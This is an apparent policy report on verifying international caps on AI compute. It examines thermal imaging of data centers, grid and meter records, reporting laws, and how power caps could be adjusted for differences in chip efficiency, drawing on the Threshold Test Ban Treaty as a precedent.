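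Drones can capture more detail than satellites because they fly closer. On August 20, 2026, SynMax flew a drone past the cooling array at Microsoft's first Fairwater facility, two months after Microsoft announced that the facility was fully operational. Some sections were warm and others were not, so SynMax concluded that the array was running under partial or rising load, but it gave no figure in megawatts. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used thermal footage to show which of the gas turbines at Colossus 1 were running. SynMax overstated its case when it called warm cooling equipment at Abilene "definitive evidence" of AI work on a particular Nvidia system, because thermal images can't distinguish heat from different kinds of chips. Drones also have to fly near the site, so a state could not use them openly over another country without permission.

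The US Landsat satellites provide free thermal images, but these are much coarser than SatVu's. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat, gives their resolution as 100 meters per pixel, with one image every 16 days and an accuracy of about 3°C. One Landsat pixel covers as much ground as about 800 SatVu pixels, so a data hall fills only a few Landsat pixels. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, Friedland and Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison used Landsat thermal images to examine a QTS data center in Atlanta. The building was visibly warmer than its surroundings, but they did not estimate its power and left changes over time to future work.

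Even whether the surrounding land warms when a data center starts operating can be disputed. An analysis of satellite temperature records found that land around data centers warmed by about 2°C on average when they began operating, but Masley argued that the reported warming was not real.

### Why heat is hard to convert into megawatts

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation a surface gives off, which depends mostly on the surface's temperature. Most of a data center's heat leaves instead in the warm air that fans blow away and the water that cooling towers evaporate.

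A rough calculation shows how little of the heat the camera detects. Suppose a 100 MW site has a roof of 100,000 square meters, the footprint Khazna announced for Ajman, and that the entire roof is 10°C warmer than it would be with the site switched off. At ordinary temperatures, a surface radiates about 6 more watts per square meter for each degree of warming:

> 100,000 m² × 10°C × 6 W ≈ 6 MW

The extra radiation is about 6 percent of the site's heat, and that share changes with the roof's insulation, the wind and the cooling system. An observer would have to infer the rest. Landsat is accurate to about 3°C, so the temperature reading alone could be off by 30 percent.

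Evaporative cooling weakens the signal further. A site that shed 100 MW entirely by evaporation would turn about 150 metric tons of water into vapor every hour. The vapor carries off the heat without warming the surfaces visible to a satellite, so a cooling tower at full load can look cooler than a dark roof in the sun. Two sites with the same power could look very different in a thermal image if one used cooling towers and the other used air-cooled chillers.

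Time of day matters because the sun also heats roofs. Full midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, the same as 100 MW spread over the roof in the example. *WGAST* (2025), which combines data from several satellites to map surface temperature, notes that they pass over between 10:00 and 12:00 local time, when the sun is already warming roofs. Night images would avoid this problem. Weather also causes gaps. *WGAST* had no usable Landsat 8 data for April because of persistent cloud and technical problems. Even under clear skies, a site with one pass every 16 days would appear in at most 23 images a year, too few to check a weekly energy budget.

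Calibrating on known sites could get around some of these difficulties. If an operator gave inspectors metered power for a year, analysts could compare it with thermal images of the same buildings in different weather and work out how to convert the images into power estimates for that cooling design. No published study seems to have made this comparison for a data center, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images as a subject for future research. The closest test was on circuit boards. *Component-wise Power Estimation of Electrical Devices Using Thermal Imaging* (Herglotz, Grosche and colleagues, 2023) used inexpensive infrared cameras to estimate the power of individual components, with an average error of 10 percent. Those cameras had a clear view of the warm parts from close by, whereas a data center's roof hides its chips from a satellite.

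Thermal images are more useful for questions with a yes-or-no answer. Wasil and colleagues recommended them for finding concealed data centers, where an unexplained warm spot is enough to justify a closer look. An inspector could also use them to check whether a hall is cold after its owner has declared it closed.

### Power errors and the efficiency gap

For a treaty about compute, uncertainty about which chips a site contains matters as well as the error in the power estimate. Suppose an observer estimates that a site has 100 MW of IT load, with a likely error of up to a factor of 1.4. If the observer knows the site has GB200 systems, its peak compute is between 89 and 174 exaFLOP/s in BF16. If it has CloudMatrix systems, the range is 38 to 75. These ranges don't overlap, so if two sites have the same power estimate and the observer knows which systems each one has, the estimate is good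 enough to show which has more peak compute. An observer who doesn't know which of the two systems a site has can only say that its peak compute is between 38 and 174 exaFLOP/s, a factor of 4.5. Even if the observer knew the power was exactly 100 MW, the range would still be 54 to 124.

Epoch AI's estimates for real sites vary even more. Two of the rows below come from its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, the latter covering a second Chinese site with Huawei chips. Compute figures are for 8-bit precision.

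| Site | Chips, as estimated | IT load | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 810 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
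| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

Horinger and Zhangbei draw almost the same power, but Horinger has 2.5 times the compute. Zhangbei is the least efficient of the six sites because it uses the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with U.S. export controls. An observer who knew only that Zhangbei drew 169 MW and assumed it used the same chips as Abilene would overestimate its compute by a factor of 6.5. Knowing the owner's nationality would not correct this error, since Horinger and Zhangbei are both Chinese.

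The last two columns depend on Epoch AI's judgment about the chips, and Epoch AI can only speculate that ByteDance owns the Bayin Ulanqab site. Mistakes about chips are also less likely than power errors to cancel out across a country. If an observer mistook 20 Huawei sites for GB200 sites, the compute estimate for every site, and therefore the total, would be too high by a factor of about 2.3.

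## Checking power use with grid records and on-site meters

Satellite images can show roughly how much power a large data center is able to draw, but an energy budget or a limit on peak draw applies to the power it actually uses, which utilities already measure. A treaty partner could most easily get permits and connection requests, which are often public. Utility data, legally required reports and declared meter readings would require more cooperation, and sealed meters read by foreign inspectors the most.

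### What happens without meters

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, estimated how much electricity 403 large American data centers used between May 2024 and April 2025. They bought a list of 675 sites from a data provider and kept those whose buildings they could identify and measure on maps and aerial images. The provider knew the power capacity of all but six, which they estimated with a statistical model. Capacity averaged 39.9 MW per site, or about 16 GW in total.

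Without meter readings, the researchers had to assume a load factor:

> electricity used = capacity × 8,760 hours × load factor

At full load, the sites would have used about 141 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) in the year. At load factors of 0.48, 0.58, 0.663 and 0.70, estimated use was 68, 82, 93 and 99 TWh. The researchers treated 0.58 as the central case because it agreed with power-flow modeling and a separate check based on PUE.

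The highest and lowest estimates differ by 31 TWh, an average draw of 3.5 GW. On the base-case figures, with a PUE of 1.2, that is enough for about a dozen simultaneous training runs of 10^27 operations, each lasting 100 days on GB200 systems. Adding more sites would not shrink the percentage difference, because the same assumption applies to all of them. Meters accurate to 1 percent, as China's efficiency standard requires, would reduce the error for these sites to less than 1 TWh.

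### Permits and connection requests

American data centers normally need air quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit documents list the generators and their capacity, and often include blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI uses them to estimate a site's planned size, but warns that backup capacity can be much lower than peak load, and that this is increasingly the case at the largest AI sites. Plans can also change, as when Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Local governments differ in what they put online.

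Europe and China have partial equivalents. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires permits for sites whose generators can together burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more, enough to produce about 20 MW of electricity at 40 percent efficiency. China requires an energy-conservation review for new projects above a modest size. The review covers their expected annual consumption, and some provinces have published the approvals.

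A developer's request for a grid connection states the number of megawatts sought, but it often overstates what the developer will build. Developers may apply in several places for a single project. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes new tariffs meant to screen out speculative projects. The U.S. Department of Energy wants to track whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Texas addressed duplicate requests in Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that requires customers seeking 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and any on-site backup generation.

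Permits and grid connection requests are better for early warning than for enforcement. They can reveal a site years before it opens, but they show planned capacity, and a site can use much less power than planned.

### Utility and grid-operator data

A utility's billing meter typically records a large customer's power draw every hour or quarter-hour, which is enough to check a peak limit as well as an energy budget. The meter records only the site's total power. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* that utilities and grid operators cannot see how a site divides its power between computing and cooling. A treaty partner with the billing data would still have to estimate PUE to find the IT load.

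Readings for individual sites are rarely public in the United States, Europe or China. American and European authorities publish hourly demand for whole grid regions, and China's energy regulator publishes monthly national totals by sector. A single site is too small to pick out in these totals. Guidi and colleagues' central estimate of 82 TWh was 1.8 percent of U.S. electricity use, which implies a national total of about 4,500 TWh. A site that drew 100 MW all year would account for about one part in 5,000 of that.

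An intelligence agency might obtain the customer records, as Wasil and colleagues proposed, but it would then have to decide whether to reveal its source. Baker and colleagues noted that third parties struggle to verify evidence from national intelligence.

A government could also hand over the records voluntarily. The other side's trust in them should depend partly on who owns the utility. State-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, so the readings would come from the state being checked. Many American utilities are private, and falsifying their records would require the utility and the data center operator to collude.

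### What the law already requires operators to report

Reporting laws cover more sites than satellites can find, but most of these laws are new or incomplete. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Sites covered | What it collects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | IT capacity of 500 kW or more, except defense and civil protection | Total and IT energy use, yearly | In force |
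| China's Energy Conservation Law | Average draw above about 9 MW | Energy use, yearly | In force |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | New loads of 75 MW or more | Duplicate requests and backup generation | In force |
| U.S. large-load registry | Loads of 50 MW or more | A list of large customers, from utilities | Approved |
| U.S. Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Data centers served by utilities | Electricity sold to data centers | Passed by Congress |
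| U.S. Form EIA-872 | IT capacity of 1 MW or more | Energy use and site characteristics, yearly | Proposed |

The EU rule comes closest to what a treaty would need. Operators report IT energy separately from total energy, so a regulator can calculate each site's average IT load and PUE. Its 500 kW reporting threshold corresponds to about 500 H100-equivalents at 1 kW each, a twentieth of the smallest site that can be reliably found in satellite images. But the EU publishes only aggregated figures, and annual reports are too infrequent to enforce a weekly energy budget.

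China's reporting threshold is 10,000 metric tons of coal equivalent a year. At the official conversion rate of 0.1229 kg per kWh, that is about 81,000 MWh, or an average of 9.3 MW. Officials can also require reports from users of half that amount. The reports go to the Chinese authorities, who would have to agree to share them.

The United States is only now building a system like this. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, has said that no source comprehensively measures data centers' energy use. Current national figures come from models, such as the one Smith and colleagues built from data on equipment shipments. In March, the EIA began with voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, where it had identified 196 companies to survey (EIA 2026).

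In November EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about nine hours to prepare. It plans to run the first survey in 2027 but has not announced the questions or whether answering will be mandatory.

Other measures collect data from utilities instead. Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1 and sent it to the president (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). The act would require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately, according to Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). Federal regulators have also approved a registry to which utilities must report loads of 50 MW or more, according to the Taiwanese outlet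 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

If both systems take effect, EIA will have two figures for roughly the same quantity, one from electricity buyers and one from sellers. On-site generation would explain part of any difference between them, and misclassified or missing sites would explain some of the rest. A treaty partner would see less than EIA does, because EIA would publish the survey results only in aggregate, under a 2018 confidentiality law. The published total could help check a national budget, but it would also include electricity used for ordinary cloud services.

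### Electricity that bypasses the grid meter

A grid meter misses any power that a site generates itself. Operators do this partly because new grid connections take years. The unpermitted gas turbines at Colossus 1, for example, supplied the site before it had its full grid connection, according to ARI. A complete account of a site therefore needs several meters:

> site energy = grid imports + on-site generation − exports − energy added to batteries

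For example, suppose a site with a PUE of 1.2 draws 70 MW from the grid and 50 MW from its own turbines. Its IT load is 100 MW, but an observer with only the grid reading would calculate 58 MW. If the site used GB200 systems, the observer would miss about 52 exaFLOP/s of compute, nearly as much as the 100 MW CloudMatrix site provides in the base case.

Air permits can show how many turbines an operator plans to install and how large they are. Federal data on running plants are less complete. Guidi and colleagues could not include generators below 25 MW because fuel use and output are not reported individually for generators that small. This affected their carbon estimates but not their electricity total, which they based on the sites' capacity. A treaty partner relying on public plant data would face the same limit. States have some of this information, and in March EIA (2026) sought a three-year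 extension for a form that inventories state air permits for generators.

Fuel deliveries give an independent estimate of how much the generators run. A 50 MW gas plant with 35 percent efficiency burns about 340,000 cubic meters of gas a day. A combined-cycle plant, which also uses the turbines' exhaust heat, might reach 55 percent efficiency and produce 79 MW from the same gas. An observer who reads the pipeline meter therefore also needs to know the type of plant, which permits and images usually show. Diesel generators with 40 percent efficiency would need about ten 30,000-liter tanker trucks a day to produce 50 MW, and satellites or local observers might notice the trucks.

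Emissions are weaker evidence. ARI cites a satellite analysis that found a 79 percent rise in peak pollutants near Colossus 1. The rise is consistent with turbines running, but wind and other sources affect the reading, so it can't be reliably converted into megawatts. Neither fuel nor emissions would show how much power a site takes directly from a nuclear plant next door, so an inspector would need a meter on the line between the two.

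### From declared readings to sealed meters

An operator could send its own meter readings to a treaty partner every day. This would be much more useful than an annual report, but the partner would have to trust the operator's equipment and software. The partner could check the readings against the utility's bills, fuel deliveries and signs of activity in satellite images. These checks would catch careless falsification but would be weaker against a government that controlled both the operator and the utility.

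Sealed meters would address this problem. Inspectors would put one on every power line into the site and one on the output of every generator. The seals would have to cover the sensors that feed each meter as well as its display. Each side could supply its own meter for the same line, so neither had to trust the other's device. A 100 MW site might need only a handful of meters at its grid connection and generators. Measuring each rack separately would take nearly 700 meters at the GB200 site in the base case.

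Baker and colleagues studied a more ambitious approach, using power meters and other sensors inside a data center to help check what the chips have done. They suggested that both sides vet the devices, which operators could add to existing hardware. Someone would still have to manufacture suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures, and they expected parties to be able to get around such systems until research on them makes substantial progress. Metering power at the site boundary is simpler because it only involves measuring the total.

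Sealed meters accurate to 1 percent would measure a 100 MW site at 99 to 101 MW, compared with 71 to 140 MW for most image-based estimates. The meters would not help find undeclared sites, so inspectors would also need a right to visit suspicious locations. Baker and colleagues suggested that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

### Precedents for shared measurement

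The closest precedent for a treaty power meter is a 1993 agreement under which Russia diluted 500 metric tons of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel for the United States. American instruments ran continuously inside sensitive Russian plants, monitoring the flow and enrichment of the uranium as workers blended it. The United States was paying for the uranium, which gave Russia a reason to accept the instruments, and a power cap might not offer a similar incentive.

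The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, but the estimates depended on the rock at the test site, and the two governments argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site with its own equipment, which helped calibrate the remote estimates. Meters at a few data centers could likewise help calibrate satellite estimates of power use, and would be easier to negotiate than meters at every data center.

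Measurement alone does not settle a dispute. When Russia and Ukraine accused each other of diverting gas in January 2009, the EU arranged for international observers at metering stations in both countries. Gas deliveries to Europe resumed only after the two countries' gas companies signed a new contract.

### Keeping load data confidential

A detailed record of a site's power use over time, known as a load curve, can reveal more than whether the site complies with a cap. ARI notes that a new model release increases demand for computing, so a competitor might use the curve to learn how popular a product was. A long, steady load might suggest a large training run. At a military site, a sudden change could show when an operation began. Less detailed data can also be sensitive. Guidi and colleagues could not publish their list of sites because their agreement with the data provider treats locations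 and infrastructure as commercially sensitive.

A treaty could limit the data that leaves the meter. Readings every quarter-hour add up to 35,040 a year, but inspectors need only 52 weekly totals to check a weekly energy budget, and only the highest reading in each period to check a peak limit. The meter could store the rest under seal for inspectors to examine if a dispute arose. But the detailed readings also help to detect tampering. Cooling demand varies with the weather, so a facility's load should usually change between a cold night and a hot afternoon. Inspectors who saw only weekly totals could not check for this.

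Wasil and colleagues suggested that countries exchange data and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as Washington and Moscow did under the START nuclear arms treaties. Military data centers would be harder to include. The EU exempts data centers used only for defense and civil protection from reporting, but a power cap with the same exemption would let a government avoid the limit by moving AI chips to military sites.

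## Adjusting the cap for unequal chip efficiency

Under a cap of 100 MW of IT load, a side with GB200 systems would have 124 exaFLOP/s and a side with CloudMatrix systems only 54, even if accurate meters showed that both were complying. Negotiators who wanted equal compute would have to adjust the caps for efficiency. The ways to do this differ in how much each government must disclose and how easily it could benefit from an inaccurate figure.

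### Four ways to set the caps

The illustrative examples here are based on the base case. Power means IT load, performance per watt is for whole systems in BF16, and the compute target is 124 exaFLOP/s, which is what 100 MW of GB200 racks provide.

The simplest adjustment is a single negotiated ratio between the two countries' caps:

> Chinese cap = American cap × negotiated ratio

With an American cap of 100 MW and a ratio of 2.3, the Chinese cap is 230 MW.

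A fleet-average adjustment starts from one compute target for both countries. Each government declares the average performance per watt of all its AI hardware, which converts the target into megawatts:

> cap = compute target ÷ declared fleet-average performance per watt

A fleet of GB200 racks that averages 1.24 teraFLOP/s per watt gets a cap of 100 MW, while a fleet of CloudMatrix systems that averages 0.54 gets 230 MW.

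Negotiators could also adjust for each type of hardware rather than each country. They would choose a reference system, here the GB200, and give every other type a coefficient equal to its performance per watt divided by the reference system's. Both countries would have the same cap, and each would add up its weighted power:

> (power of type 1 × coefficient 1) + (power of type 2 × coefficient 2) + … ≤ cap

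CloudMatrix has a coefficient of 0.43, so 230 MW of it counts as about 100 MW. Epoch AI uses a similar method to convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, weighting each type by its rated processing power.

Finally, negotiators could make no correction and count every watt as if it fed the best available chip:

> cap = compute target ÷ performance per watt of the best available chip

Under this best-chip rule, both countries get 100 MW. The target becomes a ceiling that GB200 owners can reach and CloudMatrix owners cannot.

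Published sources support a true ratio of 2.3 or 2.5 for CloudMatrix against the GB200, and about 4 for Huawei's newer Atlas 950. The table shows the Huawei side's compute at each ratio, with the Nvidia side held at 124 exaFLOP/s.

| Method | Huawei side's cap | Compute if the true ratio is 2.3 | If it is 2.5 | If it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-chip rule | 100 MW | 54 exaFLOP/s | 50 | 31 |
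| Negotiated ratio of 2.3 | 230 MW | 124 | 114 | 71 |
| Negotiated ratio of 2.5 | 250 MW | 135 | 124 | 78 |
| Negotiated ratio of 4 | 400 MW | 216 | 199 | 124 |
| Fleet average or coefficients, measured correctly | 230, 250 or 400 MW | 124 | 124 | 124 |

If the cap is adjusted for an efficiency ratio of 2.3 when the true ratio is 2.5, or the reverse, one side loses less than 10 percent of its compute. If it is adjusted for 2.3 when the true ratio is 4, the Huawei side ends up with 57 percent of the Nvidia side's compute. In the reverse case, the Huawei side ends up with 174 percent.

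### A country with both kinds of chips

China has Nvidia hardware as well as Huawei's. Suppose that 70 percent of a country's AI power goes to CloudMatrix systems and 30 percent to GB200 racks. Its average is:

> 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.75 teraFLOP/s per watt

Dividing the 124 exaFLOP/s target by this average gives a cap of about 165 MW. The coefficients give the same figure because each megawatt of the mix counts as about 0.6 MW. At 165 MW, the GB200 racks use less than a third of the power but provide half the compute.

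A negotiated ratio based on Ascend chips alone would be too generous to this country, and the best-chip rule would be too strict.

| True ratio for the Ascend systems | Cap that gives 124 exaFLOP/s | Compute if the cap uses the Ascend ratio | Compute under the best-chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 165 MW | 173 exaFLOP/s (230 MW) | 75 exaFLOP/s |
| 2.5 | 172 MW | 180 exaFLOP/s (250 MW) | 72 exaFLOP/s |
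| 4 | 211 MW | 236 exaFLOP/s (400 MW) | 59 exaFLOP/s |

A ratio of 4 is correct for the mixed fleet's Ascend systems, but applying it to the whole fleet would give that fleet nearly twice the Nvidia side's compute.

The fleet's average efficiency also has to weight each chip type by its share of power. In this example, Ascends make up about 76 percent of the chips but only 70 percent of the power. Weighting by number of chips would give an average of 0.70 teraFLOP/s per watt and a cap of about 176 MW, which would allow 6 percent too much compute.

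Even a country that used only Huawei chips would have a mixed fleet. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's 2026 production is 1.5 million chips: 430,000 of the Ascend 910C used in CloudMatrix and 1,070,000 of two versions of the Ascend 950. If both versions draw as much power as the chips in an Atlas 950 cabinet, the 2026 chips would have a combined ratio of about 3.3 to the GB200. A treaty ratio of 2.3 would be about 30% too low for them, and a ratio of 4 would be about 20% too high.

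### How a government could gain from a wrong number

Under a fleet-average cap, a government gets more compute by understating its efficiency:

> actual compute ÷ compute target = true performance per watt ÷ declared performance per watt

A government that understated its efficiency by 20 percent would get 25 percent more compute than the target. It might not have to lie, because published power figures vary widely. The United States could declare 145 kW for a GB200 rack when another published figure is 120 kW. If 120 kW were correct, the United States would exceed the target by about a fifth. China could declare the figure of about 100 kW per cabinet in Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD*, the datasheet for the newer system. If a cabinet actually drew 75 kW, China would exceed the target by a third.

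Chipmakers have the opposite incentive, because they sell their products partly on efficiency. A government that declared a figure well below its own supplier's advertising would have to explain the difference. China could plausibly do so, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to achieve less in practice than their ratings suggest, as Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. At the utilization rates a Huawei executive gave for large clusters, the ratio of useful compute would be between 2.6 and 4.6. Writing such a ratio into the treaty would compensate China for poor software, and China would keep the larger cap even if the software then improved.

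A government can also install better chips under a cap sized for worse ones. With a cap of 230 MW, a Chinese operator that replaced all its CloudMatrix systems with GB200 racks would have about 285 exaFLOP/s, 2.3 times the American total. Every 10 MW it switched would add about 7 exaFLOP/s. If the cap assumed that American chips were four times as efficient, a full switch would give China four times the American compute. Fleet-average caps have the same weakness between declarations. Chip coefficients remove it, because each new GB200 rack immediately counts at its full weight.

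The American side could do the same. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that early samples of Nvidia's next system delivered 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt when running one AI model. Under a fixed 100 MW cap, an American operator that replaced its GB200 racks with the new system could do as much of that work as 540 MW of GB200 systems, while the Chinese cap would still be 230 MW. The best-chip rule has a similar problem because someone has to keep updating the definition of "best".

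### The reward for efficient hardware

A full correction gives every country the same compute whatever chips it uses, so better chips no longer increase how much AI work a country can do. They still lower its electricity bill, but that is a weak incentive. Tom's Hardware put the price of electricity in some Chinese regions at $56 per MWh in 2025. At that price, the extra 130 MW that a CloudMatrix fleet needs to match 100 MW of GB200 racks costs about $64 million a year before cooling. That would buy about 1,600 of Nvidia's B300 chips at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, compared with the roughly 50,000 chips at the GB200 site in the base case.

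A government might want to weaken this incentive, since a treaty meant to slow AI has little reason to speed up chip development. Others would object that it wastes electricity. Negotiators could settle on a partial correction by raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1:

> Chinese cap = American cap × (true ratio)^strength

A correction strength of 0 leaves the power cap unadjusted, and a strength of 1 fully offsets the difference in chip efficiency. At 0.5, if American chips have 2.3 times the performance per watt of Chinese chips, China's cap is 152 MW. That supports 82 exaFLOP/s, about two thirds of the American total. If each country's cap followed the same rule, doubling its chips' performance per watt would give it 41 percent more compute, compared with 100 percent more with no correction and no increase with a full one.

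A correction based on FLOP/s can also give the side with less efficient chips an advantage in features that FLOP/s does not measure, such as memory. According to Tom's Hardware, CloudMatrix uses 1.8 times as much power as the GB200 per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per unit of memory capacity. Both gaps are smaller than the one for compute. With 230 MW, the Huawei side would therefore match the Nvidia side's peak compute and have about 27 percent more memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity, which would be an advantage for running trained models.

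### Who would object

American critics would point out that a negotiated ratio gives China more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and they could add the point about memory. Defenders could answer that peak compute is equal, or settle on a ratio nearer 1.8. Chinese critics would complain that a ratio of 2.3 suits CloudMatrix but would become too low for BF16 work as Huawei's customers moved to the Atlas 950.

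The extra megawatts would also matter less if the caps were loose. Patel and colleagues argued that China is short of chips rather than power, noting that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire U.S. grid has. On the assumptions above, Huawei's whole 2026 output would draw about 2.3 GW. If the American cap were 10 GW, China's would be 23 GW, which would take ten years of production at that rate to fill. The correction would then put the United States at little disadvantage at first, though a large unused allowance would increase China's incentive to acquire Nvidia chips.

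Fleet averages would worry American officials because nobody outside China could check them. Chinese officials might dislike revealing even an average, since it would show how far domestic hardware lags, but they could take some comfort that it wouldn't reveal their mix of chips. An average of 0.75 teraFLOP/s per watt might come from the 70/30 mix above or from a single type of chip with that efficiency. This ambiguity would also make American officials uneasy.

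Both governments' security agencies would probably resist chip coefficients, because someone would have to establish which chips each side has. Chipmakers might also resist an official ranking of their products, although their datasheets already make one possible. Choosing which number format to count is a harder problem. If only 8-bit floating-point work counted, CloudMatrix's coefficient would fall from 0.43 to about 0.22, and China could run about twice as many CloudMatrix systems under the cap. Chip designers could also build chips that are slow in the format the treaty counts and fast in others. Counting each chip in its most favorable format would remove much of that incentive.

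China would object most strongly to the best-chip rule. It would get 43 percent as much compute as the United States with CloudMatrix and 25 percent as much with the Atlas 950, while U.S. export controls kept it from buying the chips that set the standard. The United States could reply that both sides have the same cap, that neither has to open its cabinets, and that China would benefit from every improvement in its own chips. That answer is weak as long as the export controls remain. Some American operators would also lose, because older chips such as the H100 deliver less compute per watt than the GB200.

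### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The dispute over Soviet tests under the treaty's 150-kiloton limit turned on a similar conversion, from seismic waves to explosive yield. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the American conversion:

> seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explains why it did not suit the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the Soviet site transmits it strongly. Soviet tests therefore looked larger than American tests of the same size. In 1965, the United States exploded an 80-kiloton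 device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits seismic energy better than Nevada's, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

An American who applied the GB200's efficiency to a Huawei site would make the same kind of mistake. A CloudMatrix site that drew 230 MW would appear to run at about 285 exaFLOP/s when it ran at 124.

American officials accepted in 1977 that they needed a correction but adopted only about half the amount that the seismic data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, they wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the U.S. government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that two seismologists judged the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976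 to 1982 to be close to 150 kilotons, while proponents of the cheating charge claimed 260 to 800.

In the congressional study, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests analyzed with the same methods. Random scatter could explain both. A cautious correction for chip efficiency could cause similar false alarms. If the United States used a ratio of 1.5 where the evidence supported 2.3, a Chinese site running at exactly the permitted 124 exaFLOP/s would appear to have about 190.

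The treaty's drafters had foreseen this problem, and its 1974 *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* required each side to share geological data and the yields of two calibration tests from each distinct testing area. A 1976 White House release, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, explained that matching known yields to seismic signals would improve both sides' estimates. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the United States put off, so the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988. A compute treaty could avoid a similar delay by requiring calibration before the caps took effect.

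That summer the two governments made their joint measurements in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion at each country's test site. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the instruments. The United States favored a method that ran a cable down a hole beside the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. At the Nevada test, this method gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department said the test complied. The treaty already allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, and a power cap would need a similar tolerance.

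The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* credits the experiment with making ratification possible in 1990. That year's American compliance report also dropped the charge of "likely" violations. The calibration probably helped, but relations between Washington and Moscow were improving at the same time. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the delay was due more to American officials who opposed further limits on testing than to any real difficulty in measuring yields. Paine worked for an advocacy group with a stake in the dispute, but the congressional study also found no need for the accusations. Opponents of a treaty can use a disputed conversion factor as a technical reason to reject it, and they could use a chip efficiency ratio the same way, since its published values range from 2.3 to 4.6.

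### A joint test of chip efficiency

A chip test could follow the plan of the 1988 experiment and would be far cheaper to repeat, since it destroys nothing. The two governments would choose one site in each country, and the visiting team would select a system at random from those in use. They would have to test whole systems, because a single Ascend chip without its 16-rack network would look too efficient. Both teams would connect meters at the same boundary, such as the output of the power distribution units, and run an agreed set of jobs:

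- dense matrix arithmetic in BF16, FP8 and INT8, to find the peak rate in each format
- a training job on a published model, long enough for temperatures and power to settle
- the same finished model serving a fixed set of requests

The result for each job is the number of operations, or the amount of text produced, per unit of energy. If each meter were accurate to 1 percent and the errors were independent, the meters would add only about 0.03 of uncertainty to a ratio of 2.3. Negotiators would still have to decide how much weight to give each job. If they weighted FLOP/s and memory bandwidth equally, for instance, the ratio would be about 2.0.

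The host would have a reason to make its system perform badly, for example by slowing the chips' clocks or using poor software. To counter this, the visiting team could check the clock settings and run its own code, and the better of the two teams' results would count. Private researchers already publish hardware comparisons. For example, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) covers Huawei, Nvidia and AMD systems running the same Chinese model.

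Their results also show a limit of the comparison with nuclear testing. They reported a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days of the model's release, far faster than new hardware could explain. A chip calibration goes out of date with each major software release, at least for jobs that depend on software, whereas a good calibration of a test site lasts because the rock under it stays the same for millions of years. A chip's peak rate in a given format is more stable, which is a reason to base the ratio on it even though it describes real work less well.

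Both countries also had the same 150-kiloton limit, and the geology affected only how well each could measure the other's tests. An efficiency correction, by contrast, determines how many megawatts a country may use, so any change to it benefits one side.

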